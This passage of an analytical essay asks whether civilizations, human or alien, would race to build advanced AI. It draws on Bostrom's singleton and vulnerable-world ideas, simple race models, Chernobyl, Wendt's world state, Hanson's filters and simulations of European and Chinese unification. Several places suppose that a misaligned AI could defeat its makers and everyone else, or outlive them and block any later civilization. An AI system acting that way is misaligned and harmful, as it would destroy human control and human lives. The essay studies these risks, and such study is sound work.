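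All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom says that intelligent species with this ability may in the long run develop very differently from those without it. In an AI race, this ability removes the fifth condition, that no one can enforce an agreement to go slowly. A singleton could hold every developer to the same pace even if they hated each other and the prize was enormous.

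### Which dangers unity removes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

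- States can't police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- There are many actors with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

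Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The third part may not hold for every species, since aliens could have a narrower range of motives than humans.

A civilization can be vulnerable in four ways, and unity helps with some more than others.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
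| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing everywhere |
| A few powerful actors have reason to do something destructive | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
| Many actors each have reason to do a little damage | A much more severe form of global warming | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
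| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Neither |

Bostrom counts an AI race among the dangers in the second row. With effective global governance, the solution is simple, because the authority can forbid anyone from launching an AI before it is safe.

If dangerous AI became cheap enough to build at home, it would move to the first row, and an authority over governments would no longer be enough. Bostrom describes a system that might then be needed, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behavior. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. A world government that refused to watch its citizens so closely could prevent a race between countries and still fail to stop a lone developer. It would then not be a full singleton by Bostrom's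 definition, because it could not prevent every threat to its own existence.

The last row is different because coordination doesn't help. The people responsible would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Failure without a race

In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong rather than the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps explain why the Americans built the bomb, but scientists in a united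 world who tested the same design with the same theory would have been just as surprised.

The basic race model has no room for such mistakes, because a team that takes full precautions is always safe. Suppose instead that an AI has a chance q of causing a disaster even when its makers take every precaution they know of. The winner's AI is then safe with probability s(1 − q), where s is the safety level, so the chance of disaster is

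1 − s(1 − q).

This extension is an illustration, not a published result. Two teams with maximum enmity, no information about capabilities and μ = 1 still choose s = 0.5, because the new risk reduces a team's gain and loss from cutting safety by the same proportion. A unified civilization has no rival, so it chooses s = 1.

If q is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 65 percent for the two hostile teams and 30 percent for the unified civilization. Unity removes more than half the risk, but few people would accept what remains. Unity helps more when AI is easier to make safe. It lowers the risk from 55 to 10 percent if q is 0.1, but only from 90 to 80 percent if q is 0.8.

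A single authority can also wait for q to fall. Suppose q starts at 30 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its current value each year. While the authority waits, people go without the benefits of AI, and something else might go wrong. If each year of delay reduces the value of eventual success by a fixed percentage, the authority should wait until another year of safety research would add less expected value than the delay would remove.

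| Value lost per year of waiting | Best time to deploy | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | After 33 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | After 12 years | 8% |
| 5% | Immediately | 30% |

Hostile rivals would struggle to wait 12 years because each would expect the other to deploy first. Being able to wait could therefore benefit a patient authority even more than being free to take full precautions.

But q may not fall just because time passes. If researchers could learn to control a powerful AI only by running one, they would learn little by waiting. And if nobody could ever make such an AI safe, the authority would have to refrain from building one for as long as it ruled. Bostrom thinks stopping technological development in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that giving up a particularly dangerous line of research can make sense.

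### Haste from inside

The last row of the table could describe an aging ruler who has a 5 percent chance of dying each year and cares only about an AI that succeeds within the ruler's lifetime. Even with no rival on the planet, this ruler would deploy the AI immediately and accept a 30 percent chance of disaster.

Rivalry could also return within the government. In *Singleton*, an online discussion of world government, one commenter argues that a single government would have all the internal problems of today's governments, and that conflicts between states would probably turn into conflicts between interest groups. In the basic race model with μ = 1, five departments that don't know who is ahead take full precautions as long as losing to another department is no more than a fifth as bad as a disaster. A department that would lose only part of its budget easily meets this condition. But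 in a dictatorship where the losers of a power struggle face execution, losing could be almost as bad for a minister as a disaster (an enmity close to 1), and the departments might be as reckless as hostile states.

Unlike rival states, departments under a single authority have a superior who can order them to be careful. As with policing in insect colonies, these orders work only if someone can find out who is cheating. A ruler depends on officials for information, and officials may have good reason to hide bad news. If warnings have to pass through six officials, and each official passes on 90 percent of them, about half reach the ruler.

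Officials may also want different things from the people they serve. Bostrom suggests, for example, that officials who fund particle physics may care more about satisfying curiosity and less about avoiding risk than the public that pays for the experiments.

The 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, involved haste and hidden information. On the night of April 26, the crew of its fourth reactor was running a safety test that had failed in earlier years. If they missed this chance, they might have had to wait about another year for the next planned shutdown. They continued after the reactor's power had fallen too low, and withdrew nearly all the control rods. When they tried to shut the reactor down, the graphite tips of the returning rods briefly raised its power, which helped cause the explosion.

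Soviet engineers had known about this effect since 1983, when they saw it while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania. The designers promised to fix it but had not, and the operating instructions didn't explain the danger. In 1975, a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had suffered a partial meltdown. That reactor belonged to the secretive ministry that also made nuclear weapons, while another ministry ran Chernobyl, and the Chernobyl operators never received the details of the accident.

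The Chernobyl crew's haste didn't come from a race, since nobody else was about to run the same test first. But the Soviet Union was not a singleton, and the Cold War probably made its officials more secretive than those of a united world would need to be. The accident is therefore evidence that central authority doesn't guarantee care, but weaker evidence of how often a singleton would fail.

### One mistake for everyone

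After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearest town, and they did not tell the world until April 28. By then, workers at a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation and the Swedish government was asking questions. A planet under a single authority would have no outside government to detect an accident and ask about it.

The general problem, Bostrom writes, is that "all the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, a badly run state may fall behind its neighbors, lose people to emigration, or face an invasion. It can also borrow its neighbors' inventions and copy their reforms. A bad singleton would have no neighbors to correct it in these ways.

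Dividing a planet among many countries may not spread the risk from a powerful misaligned AI, though, because an AI that could defeat its makers might well defeat everyone else too. Each country's safety then depends on the judgment of all the others. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance of a mistaken deployment was 40 percent with ten independent developers and 5 percent with one. One authority is therefore safer when a single mistake would be final. A divided civilization may do better with smaller failures, because an accident in one country can discredit a bad method before others come to rely on it.

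A singleton could try to have both advantages. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. It could also ask several independent groups to review each system before deployment. In the example with ten developers, a majority vote nearly eliminated the risk, provided that everyone obeyed the result, and a singleton could enforce it.

Under a single authority, reviewers who had all learned the same official theory of AI safety could make the same mistakes, and a dictator could overrule them. Neither a world republic nor a world dictatorship would have outside rivals, but one could be much better than the other at catching its own mistakes.

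### Rivals beyond the planet

A government that rules its whole planet still isn't a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations are within reach. Several singletons can exist in the universe only if they are too far apart to affect each other. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problems of competition will return whenever civilizations from two planets meet.

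Distance also makes it harder to enforce rules. Suppose a colony ten light-years away secretly starts building a forbidden AI. Even if an informant there reports the project immediately, the home government learns of it after ten years, and its order to stop takes another ten to arrive. Any project that takes less than 20 years would be finished by then. The government could let local inspectors act without asking, but then the colony's safety would depend on their judgment, and the inspectors might in time become a rival authority.

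These problems probably arise after the first dangerous AI. If Garrett is right that AI arrives long before a civilization can settle other planets, an authority governing one planet could manage the first deployment before it had any colonies. Alien neighbors could still be a threat, but the authority would have little reason to hurry unless it thought they were close enough to matter.

### Would unity come in time?

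A single authority can prevent a race to build AI only if it forms before AI is built. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend toward larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international organizations. Better surveillance, communication and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form. But Bostrom gives no date, so we can't infer from his prediction that a singleton would form before AI is built.

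The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that anarchy need not make states hostile. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he went further and argued that anarchy among states eventually leads to a world state, for two reasons. Military competition makes weapons, and therefore wars, more destructive. People and groups also want others to recognize them as equals, and they will fight until they get this recognition.

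Wendt expects these pressures to move the world through five stages. At first, states recognize no rights in one another. They then accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Next they learn to settle disputes without violence, and then begin to defend each other against attack. Finally, they transfer to a world state the right to use organized violence. The process can go backward for a time. A conqueror might unite the planet by force, for instance, but Wendt thinks the conquered would eventually break away unless the conqueror recognized them as equals.

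Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, although his argument doesn't depend on the date. As evidence of the trend, he cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. On average, the number halved about once every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 communities to one would take roughly another 2,000 years, so Wendt's guess would require consolidation to happen at least ten times as fast. But the number of states rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent.

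Few scholars share Wendt's confidence that a world state is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls him "somewhat of an outlier". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that almost nothing except death is beyond the power of human free will, so a world state is not inevitable.

The two halves of Wendt's argument don't apply equally well to aliens. Any species whose rival groups compete to build weapons could find war too destructive. The desire for recognition is harder to generalize, because Wendt takes it from Hegel's account of human beings. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) adds that liberal democracy is incompatible with each state's right to decide alone when to kill foreigners. That argument depends on political ideas that another species might never have.

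Wendt's world state might not stop an AI race even if it formed in time. It only needs to control organized violence and can leave the economy and local politics to its members. Companies on such a planet could still race to build AI unless the world state treated it as a weapon.

On Earth, political unity will probably come too late. Humans are already building powerful AI, and even Wendt's guess puts a world state in the twenty-second century or later. A frightening new danger could speed up unification, but the Cold War is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom points out that both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet they spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and agreed to only limited disarmament after decades of effort. He also warns that there could be very little time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection from it, or that the protection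 might be needed before the danger is clear.

Events could happen in a different order on other planets. A species might unite while it still fought with swords, perhaps because it lived on a single, easily governed continent. Another might develop computers so slowly that it had thousands of years to form a world government. Earth's order therefore shouldn't be treated as a rule, but nobody knows how common these alternatives are.

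### The case for continued competition

Assadi gives reasons to think competition may continue for a very long time. He calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, almost everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that this should happen.

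Assadi looks for anything that could prevent such an outcome and finds three possibilities.

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Separate powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a government.
- Defense could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. With G for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage, this gives

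P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G or C).

Assadi proposes no numbers. If each factor were 50 percent, the chance would be at least 12.5 percent. For this minimum to fall below 1 percent with three equal factors, each would have to be below about 22 percent. Someone who dismisses the possibility therefore has to consider at least one of the three factors fairly unlikely.

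There are grounds for hope about the second. Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who stopped overfishing without outside enforcement. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. States might one day coordinate in a similar way by using machines to enforce treaties automatically, if each side could trust the software.

A 2015 programming contest suggests how hard that trust would be to establish. Contestants had to write a nuclear inspection program that looked trustworthy to expert judges but would confirm fake warheads as real. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. The same difficulty would apply to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, which works only if its followers can tell who is breaking it.

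The third possibility is less promising for AI. Some isolated island peoples kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them, but a powerful misaligned AI might be able to reach everyone on a planet.

Assadi argues against world government, noting that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life. This is a good objection to the hope that humanity will control its entire future, but it matters much less for AI. The most patient authority in the three waiting examples needed only 33 years. A world empire that fell apart after two centuries could still have prevented a race during the most dangerous part of AI development, provided those centuries came at the right time and its successors didn't restart the race.

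### When a race produces the ruler

An AI race might also unify a civilization. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result when one group gains a decisive lead in AI, since that group could use its technology to stop everyone else from catching up. Assadi compares this to the industrial revolution, which took Britain from about 1 percent of the world's economic output to about 15 percent. A similar acceleration today could take a country from 15 percent to about 95 percent, which might be enough to conquer the world.

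This kind of unity comes too late to prevent the race that creates it. Suppose that in each civilization two hostile teams race to build AI, with a 50 percent chance of disaster, as in the basic model, and that the winner always becomes a singleton if its AI is safe. Then half of these civilizations are destroyed and the other half end up united. The survivors took the same risk as those that were destroyed, but an observer who saw only the survivors would find that they were all singletons, and might mistake this selection effect for evidence that unity had protected them.

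The prospect of permanent rule could also make the race worse. Losing to a rival that will rule forever may seem almost as bad as a disaster, and worse than losing to one that will soon share power. Enmity between rivals is therefore likely to be higher when the winner can more easily become a singleton. A negotiated union would avoid this problem if it protected everyone's interests in advance, but the rivals would have to agree to it before any side expected to win outright.

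### Can there be too much coordination?

The economist Robin Hanson, who coined the term Great Filter, doubts that more coordination makes a civilization more likely to spread through space. *Two Types of Future Filters* distinguishes between disasters that a world government might have prevented and those that a world government causes. In the second kind, a government stops its people from settling other stars, perhaps because it fears that the colonists' descendants will become more powerful than it is. Hanson is about equally worried about both kinds, and doesn't know whether more or less world government would be better.

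His argument depends on how much life a disaster would have to destroy to stop life from ever spreading. Earth may remain habitable for another 1.5 billion years, so even if a war killed all humans and most animals, evolution would probably have time to produce another intelligent species. The war would then only delay the spread of life, whereas a government that blocked expansion for as long as life survived would prevent it.

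In a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson names a stable and restrictive world government as the biggest obstacle ahead. He now estimates that advanced life has half a billion years left. He thinks that once innovation had run out, such a government would need only to keep its abilities and its control of Earth, not to be flexible or inventive. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries in particular about a world government that is good at achieving bad goals. Assadi quotes a related argument from the economist Bryan Caplan, that a global totalitarian state could become more stable by stagnating, because it would have no competitors to fall behind and "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow.

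Hanson's argument is weakest on how long the government must last. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of losing control each year, it would last about a million years on average, or 0.2 percent of the time required. Although Hanson expects that if one world civilization fell, the same trends would probably lead later ones toward world government too, each collapse would give someone another chance to leave.

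Hanson's reason for discounting the first kind of disaster is also weaker for AI than for war. Life can recover from a war once the fighting stops, but a misaligned AI might survive its makers and prevent any new civilization from developing.

Stagnation and misaligned AI are also different failures. Hanson asks what could stop a civilization from spreading visibly through space. A cautious government that kept its people at home for ten million years would fail by that standard, but its people would still be alive and would never have lost control of an AI. They might be miserable and deprived of a great deal, but a later generation could still change course, which would be impossible if a misaligned AI had killed their ancestors.

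## Which kinds of civilization reach advanced AI

Premise 6, that most technological civilizations meet the conditions for a race, covers only civilizations that become able to build AI. It leaves out intelligent species that die out before then, as well as societies that might never build AI, such as one whose world government kept its people at home and discouraged invention. The civilizations it covers may therefore not be typical. Races will be more common among them than among intelligent species in general if becoming able to build AI takes a history of fierce competition, and rarer if it takes unusual skill at cooperation.

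### A chain of contests

Maxime Riché, an independent researcher, argued in 2025 that whoever shapes a spacefaring civilization will have come through a series of contests in which the winners take a large share and sometimes nearly everything. These contests are between kinds of life chemistry, then planets, species, regions, countries, companies and finally individuals. He expects the winners to be carbon-based and to belong to a social, land-dwelling species that is good at learning from others. They would live in a populous region with easy trade, under a government that rewards science and commerce.

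Riché suggests that some of the contests might eliminate only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the competitors. Even if each of the seven eliminated only half, fewer than 1 percent would get through all of them. But he doesn't estimate how strong any of the contests is, and he admits that he doesn't review the arguments against his view. Some of his evidence is also doubtful. He says that only countries that value science and economic freedom are still in the race on Earth, yet China, the closest rival to the United States in AI, is a one-party state with an economic planning agency.

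Riché's question also differs from premise 6. He weights civilizations by the resources their descendants will control, so those that expand early and keep others out count most. In a count of AI races, a civilization matters even if it arrives late or dies out when it builds its first powerful AI. The last five contests are between groups on the same planet, so they may help predict which group on a divided planet builds AI, but they can't show that divided planets build it more often than united ones.

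The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition limits which technologies and ways of organizing society can last, which could explain why alien civilizations might also race to build advanced AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, he agreed with the saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

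Japan's history fits this account. After more than a century of civil war, the Tokugawa family united the country around 1600. Its government restricted foreign contact, and Japanese gunsmiths made few improvements to their weapons over the next two centuries. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports. The government agreed the next year, and its successor built modern industry and armed forces within a few decades. A planet under a single authority would have no foreign power to force it out of isolation.

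Historians who study inventions in detail often reject explanations like Dafoe's because they see people making choices that could have gone another way. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. The bicycle could have looked different, but it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal. The pressure to adopt new technology also varies over time, and some political scientists link its strength to how power is distributed among states. Being divided into separate states therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a civilization will progress rapidly.

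### Did division make Europe inventive?

The best-known evidence that political division helps comes from Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited because no empire after Rome united it. Rival states had to improve their institutions to survive, and no ruler could suppress a new idea everywhere. The economic historian Joel Mokyr describes a competitive market for ideas, in which thinkers who offended one ruler could move to another's territory.

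In a common example, the king of Portugal refused to pay for Christopher Columbus's voyage, so Columbus asked elsewhere and eventually persuaded the Spanish monarchs. In China, the imperial court stopped sending out its great fleets in the 1430s, and there was no rival Chinese ruler to send out others.

An unpopular idea is more likely to find a backer when power is divided. If 20 independent powers each have a 10 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single authority with the same attitude. The unilateralist's curse involves the same arithmetic. Divided power makes both good and dangerous ideas harder to suppress, so the civilizations most likely to invent AI could also be the least able to delay it.

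Some historical cases don't fit the theory, though. The united Han and Tang empires produced paper and woodblock printing. Southeast Asia was more divided than Europe but did not start an industrial revolution. According to an excerpt on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Scheidel and Mokyr accept that division also has drawbacks, such as tariffs and more frequent wars, but think the stronger incentives to innovate outweigh them. A few medium-sized states may do better than one empire or hundreds of tiny states.

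Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, ask why Europe stayed divided while China united. They split the world's land into 65,641 hexagonal cells, each about a day's walk from center to corner. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs to AD 1500 in five-year steps. Productive cells get into more conflicts. When states i and j fight over a cell, i takes it with probability

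Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + T)],

where Y is the total productivity of a state's land and T is how much the terrain and climate hinder conquest. On easy ground (T = 0), a state with three times its rival's resources wins 75 percent of the time. In country rugged enough for T to be 2, it wins 25 percent of the time, its rival wins 8 percent, and the rest of the wars change nothing. Cells on a border can also break away.

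The researchers measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's land and adding the results, which gives 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. Over 30 simulations, China's score rose to nearly 1 by the end, while Europe's was still about 0.2. China has a large, fertile northern plain from which one state could dominate the rest, whereas Europe's good farmland lies in several areas separated by mountains or sea.

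To find out which features mattered, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed them in turn. Without obstacles to conquest, Europe still united later than China, but an empire from the east eventually conquered the west. Making all land equally productive hardly changed the original result. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the researchers made both changes. In another test, they started with the map of AD 250 and added random crises. If the Roman Empire collapsed, it never came back, but China reunited after every collapse.

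The simulation therefore supports the idea that geography can keep a region divided. It doesn't show that division leads to invention, because it leaves out improvements in weapons and any effect of division on economic growth. That claim still rests on the work of historians such as Scheidel and Mokyr.

The simulation also can't predict how often alien planets unite. At first it produced large empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, where none existed. The results looked more like the real Americas only after the researchers accounted for the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertilizer in the Andes. Nobody would know which local details to add for another planet. Still, a world with one dominant fertile plain seems more likely to unite early than a world with several separate ones.

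### Slow is different from never

United civilizations may still reach AI even if they invent things more slowly. Suppose a divided species takes 10,000 years to go from its first farms to AI, and a united one takes 100,000. Both periods are short compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which a planet can support complex life. If something permanently stops one civilization in a million each year, about 99 percent of the divided ones and 90 percent of the united ones would reach AI.

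Slowness alone would make united civilizations a third as likely as competing ones to reach advanced AI only if the yearly chance of a permanent stop were about 1 in 82,000. Competition could have a larger effect if united civilizations tend to stop inventing for good. The Tokugawa government lasted about 265 years, so we can't infer from it whether a world government could prevent change for a million years.

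Riché thinks speed matters for a different reason. He expects early civilizations to occupy the space around them and prevent or reshape later ones. This might greatly reduce the number of slow civilizations that ever build AI, but only if the early ones do expand, and astronomers have seen no sign of that.

### Cooperation and survival

Advanced technology also requires large-scale cooperation. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that one Dutch company, ASML, builds with German mirrors, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, give the greatest advantage to militaries backed by a strong industrial base. Military competition can therefore favor societies in which millions of strangers work together.

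This cooperation is needed mostly within societies, and it can coexist with extreme hostility toward outsiders, as the wars between ant supercolonies show. Needing a large industrial base may leave a planet with fewer and bigger rivals, but two rivals are enough for a race.

Riché also expects most civilizations to develop some shared norms, because any large project has to deal with free riders and with agents who neglect the interests of those they work for. He thinks the incentives described by game theory would push societies toward reciprocity, fairness and proportionate punishment. Aliens who reached AI might then be both competitive and good at keeping bargains. But in Han and colleagues' model, reciprocity gives little protection when a decisive prize is only a few rounds away.

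A very violent species might destroy itself before it could build AI. Humans have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If a civilization needs 80 years to get from such weapons to powerful AI and has a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each year, it has a 45 percent chance of surviving that long. With an annual risk of 0.1 percent, its chance of surviving is 92 percent, and with an annual risk of 5 percent, it is under 2 percent.

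Competition could raise the yearly risk but shorten the dangerous period. A calmer civilization with a yearly risk of only 0.2 percent would have just a 45 percent chance of surviving to reach advanced AI if that took 400 years. Peaceful civilizations are therefore more likely to get there only if their lower yearly risk more than makes up for any extra time they take. Riché also expects self-destruction to eliminate more of the civilizations that cooperate badly or spend a long time with dangerous weapons. He thinks this effect is probably much weaker than the effect of the contests he describes, but he doesn't estimate the size of either.

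A terrible war might only delay a civilization from reaching advanced AI. In one projection from 2022, a large nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 5 billion people and leave some 3 billion alive. Riché suggests that a society rebuilding after such a setback might develop different norms, giving the same species another attempt with a new culture.

Surviving the nuclear age also might not prepare a species for AI. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other partly because they expect retaliation. A decisive lead in AI could remove that threat of retaliation, so rivals who had avoided nuclear war for decades might still race to build AI.

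### The view from the last room

Kristian Rönn warns in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* that Earth's history may be a misleading basis for the common belief that cooperation usually wins in the end, because only planets where cooperation succeeded have anyone to look back on it.

Rönn's hypothesis is that life carries the seeds of its own destruction. Natural selection can favor a trait that helps its carriers for a while and then ruins everyone. For example, starving cells of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* form colonies that share resources. Cheats that take without contributing can spread through a colony until it dies out. Rönn also points to the bacteria that began releasing oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago and poisoned much of the life around them.

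He illustrates the problem with 10 billion sealed rooms, each containing its own ecosystem. In effect, each room has a one-in-six chance of dying out in every generation. After 126 generations, the expected number of living rooms is

10¹⁰ × (5/6)¹²⁶ ≈ 1.

The inhabitants of the last room would see a long record of stability. A standard rule puts the chance of something that has never happened in n trials at 1/(n + 2). By that rule, they would estimate their risk for the next generation at less than 1 percent, when it would still be 17 percent.

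The comparison works best for the billions of years before Earth had any intelligent observers. In Rönn's story the rooms have inhabitants from the start, so nearly everyone who ever lives is in an early generation. Someone in generation 126 might therefore have a reason to doubt that the risk was so high, although philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Earth had no observers early on, so those who arose later would find a long record of survival whether or not life is fragile.

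Rönn says he doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true. In reply to a reader, he wrote that one of the strongest objections is that life may be too diverse for any single harmful trait to destroy all of it. As long as some organisms survive, their populations could settle into a new balance. His own examples fit this objection, since each disaster killed a colony or many species but not all life. A technological civilization might be more fragile, because one weapon or AI system could reach all of its members.

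Rönn's warning is about how easy cooperation is on an average planet. Civilizations that reach AI are not average, and they could be more cooperative than the rest, but only if cooperation helped them survive. Suppose half of all civilizations are cooperative and half are not. If 90 percent of the cooperative ones and 30 percent of the others survive until AI, then 75 percent of those that reach it are cooperative. If 60 percent of both kinds survive, the share stays at 50 percent. The inhabitants of Rönn's last room survived by luck, not by being more careful than anyone else, and that luck gave them no protection in the next generation.

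### How many arrivals would be united?

Suppose that 30 percent of intelligent species unite before they can build AI and that, after accounting for both competition and self-destruction, united species are a third as likely as divided ones to reach advanced AI. Out of 100 species, we would then expect as many of the 30 united ones to reach it as of 10 divided ones. United species would make up 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5 percent, of those that reach advanced AI.

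Suppose that half of the divided species that would have reached AI destroy themselves first. Then 35 reach it instead of 70, and the united share rises to 10/45, or about 22 percent. If unity were the only thing that could prevent a race, premise 6 would be true in both cases, because most species that reach AI would be divided.

Other assumptions give very different results. In the table below, 30 percent of species still unite early, and only the other two numbers change.

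| United species' chance of reaching AI, before counting self-destruction | No divided species destroy themselves | Half do | Nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as divided species | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| One third as high | 12.5% | 22% | 59% |
| One tenth as high | 4% | 8% | 30% |

The result is sensitive to small differences in yearly risk. Over 80 years, a yearly risk of about 0.9 percent destroys half of the divided species, and a risk of about 2.8 percent destroys nine in ten. In the middle row, united civilizations are a small minority of those that reach advanced AI at the lower risk and a majority at the higher risk.

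Nobody knows how many species unite early, how much unity reduces their chance of reaching AI, or how many divided species destroy themselves first. Earth's history is weak evidence about how many unite early because it is a single case. Humans are reaching advanced AI while divided. The chance of this would be 87.5 percent if united civilizations were 12.5 percent of those that reach advanced AI, and 41 percent if they were 59 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give the first a 68 percent probability.

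Comparing China with Europe doesn't settle how much unity slows invention, because both were regions of a divided planet. Chinese emperors had foreign enemies, and Chinese inventors could learn from abroad. Nobody has observed invention under a single planetary government, which would have no foreign enemies and no foreign inventions to copy.

Earth's survival is even weaker evidence about how often civilizations destroy themselves. Any divided civilization that reaches advanced AI must have avoided self-destruction until then, whether half of such civilizations do so or only a tenth. Near misses are more informative because people live to record them, but historians would also need to know how close each one came to disaster and how a different species would have reacted to the same false alarm.
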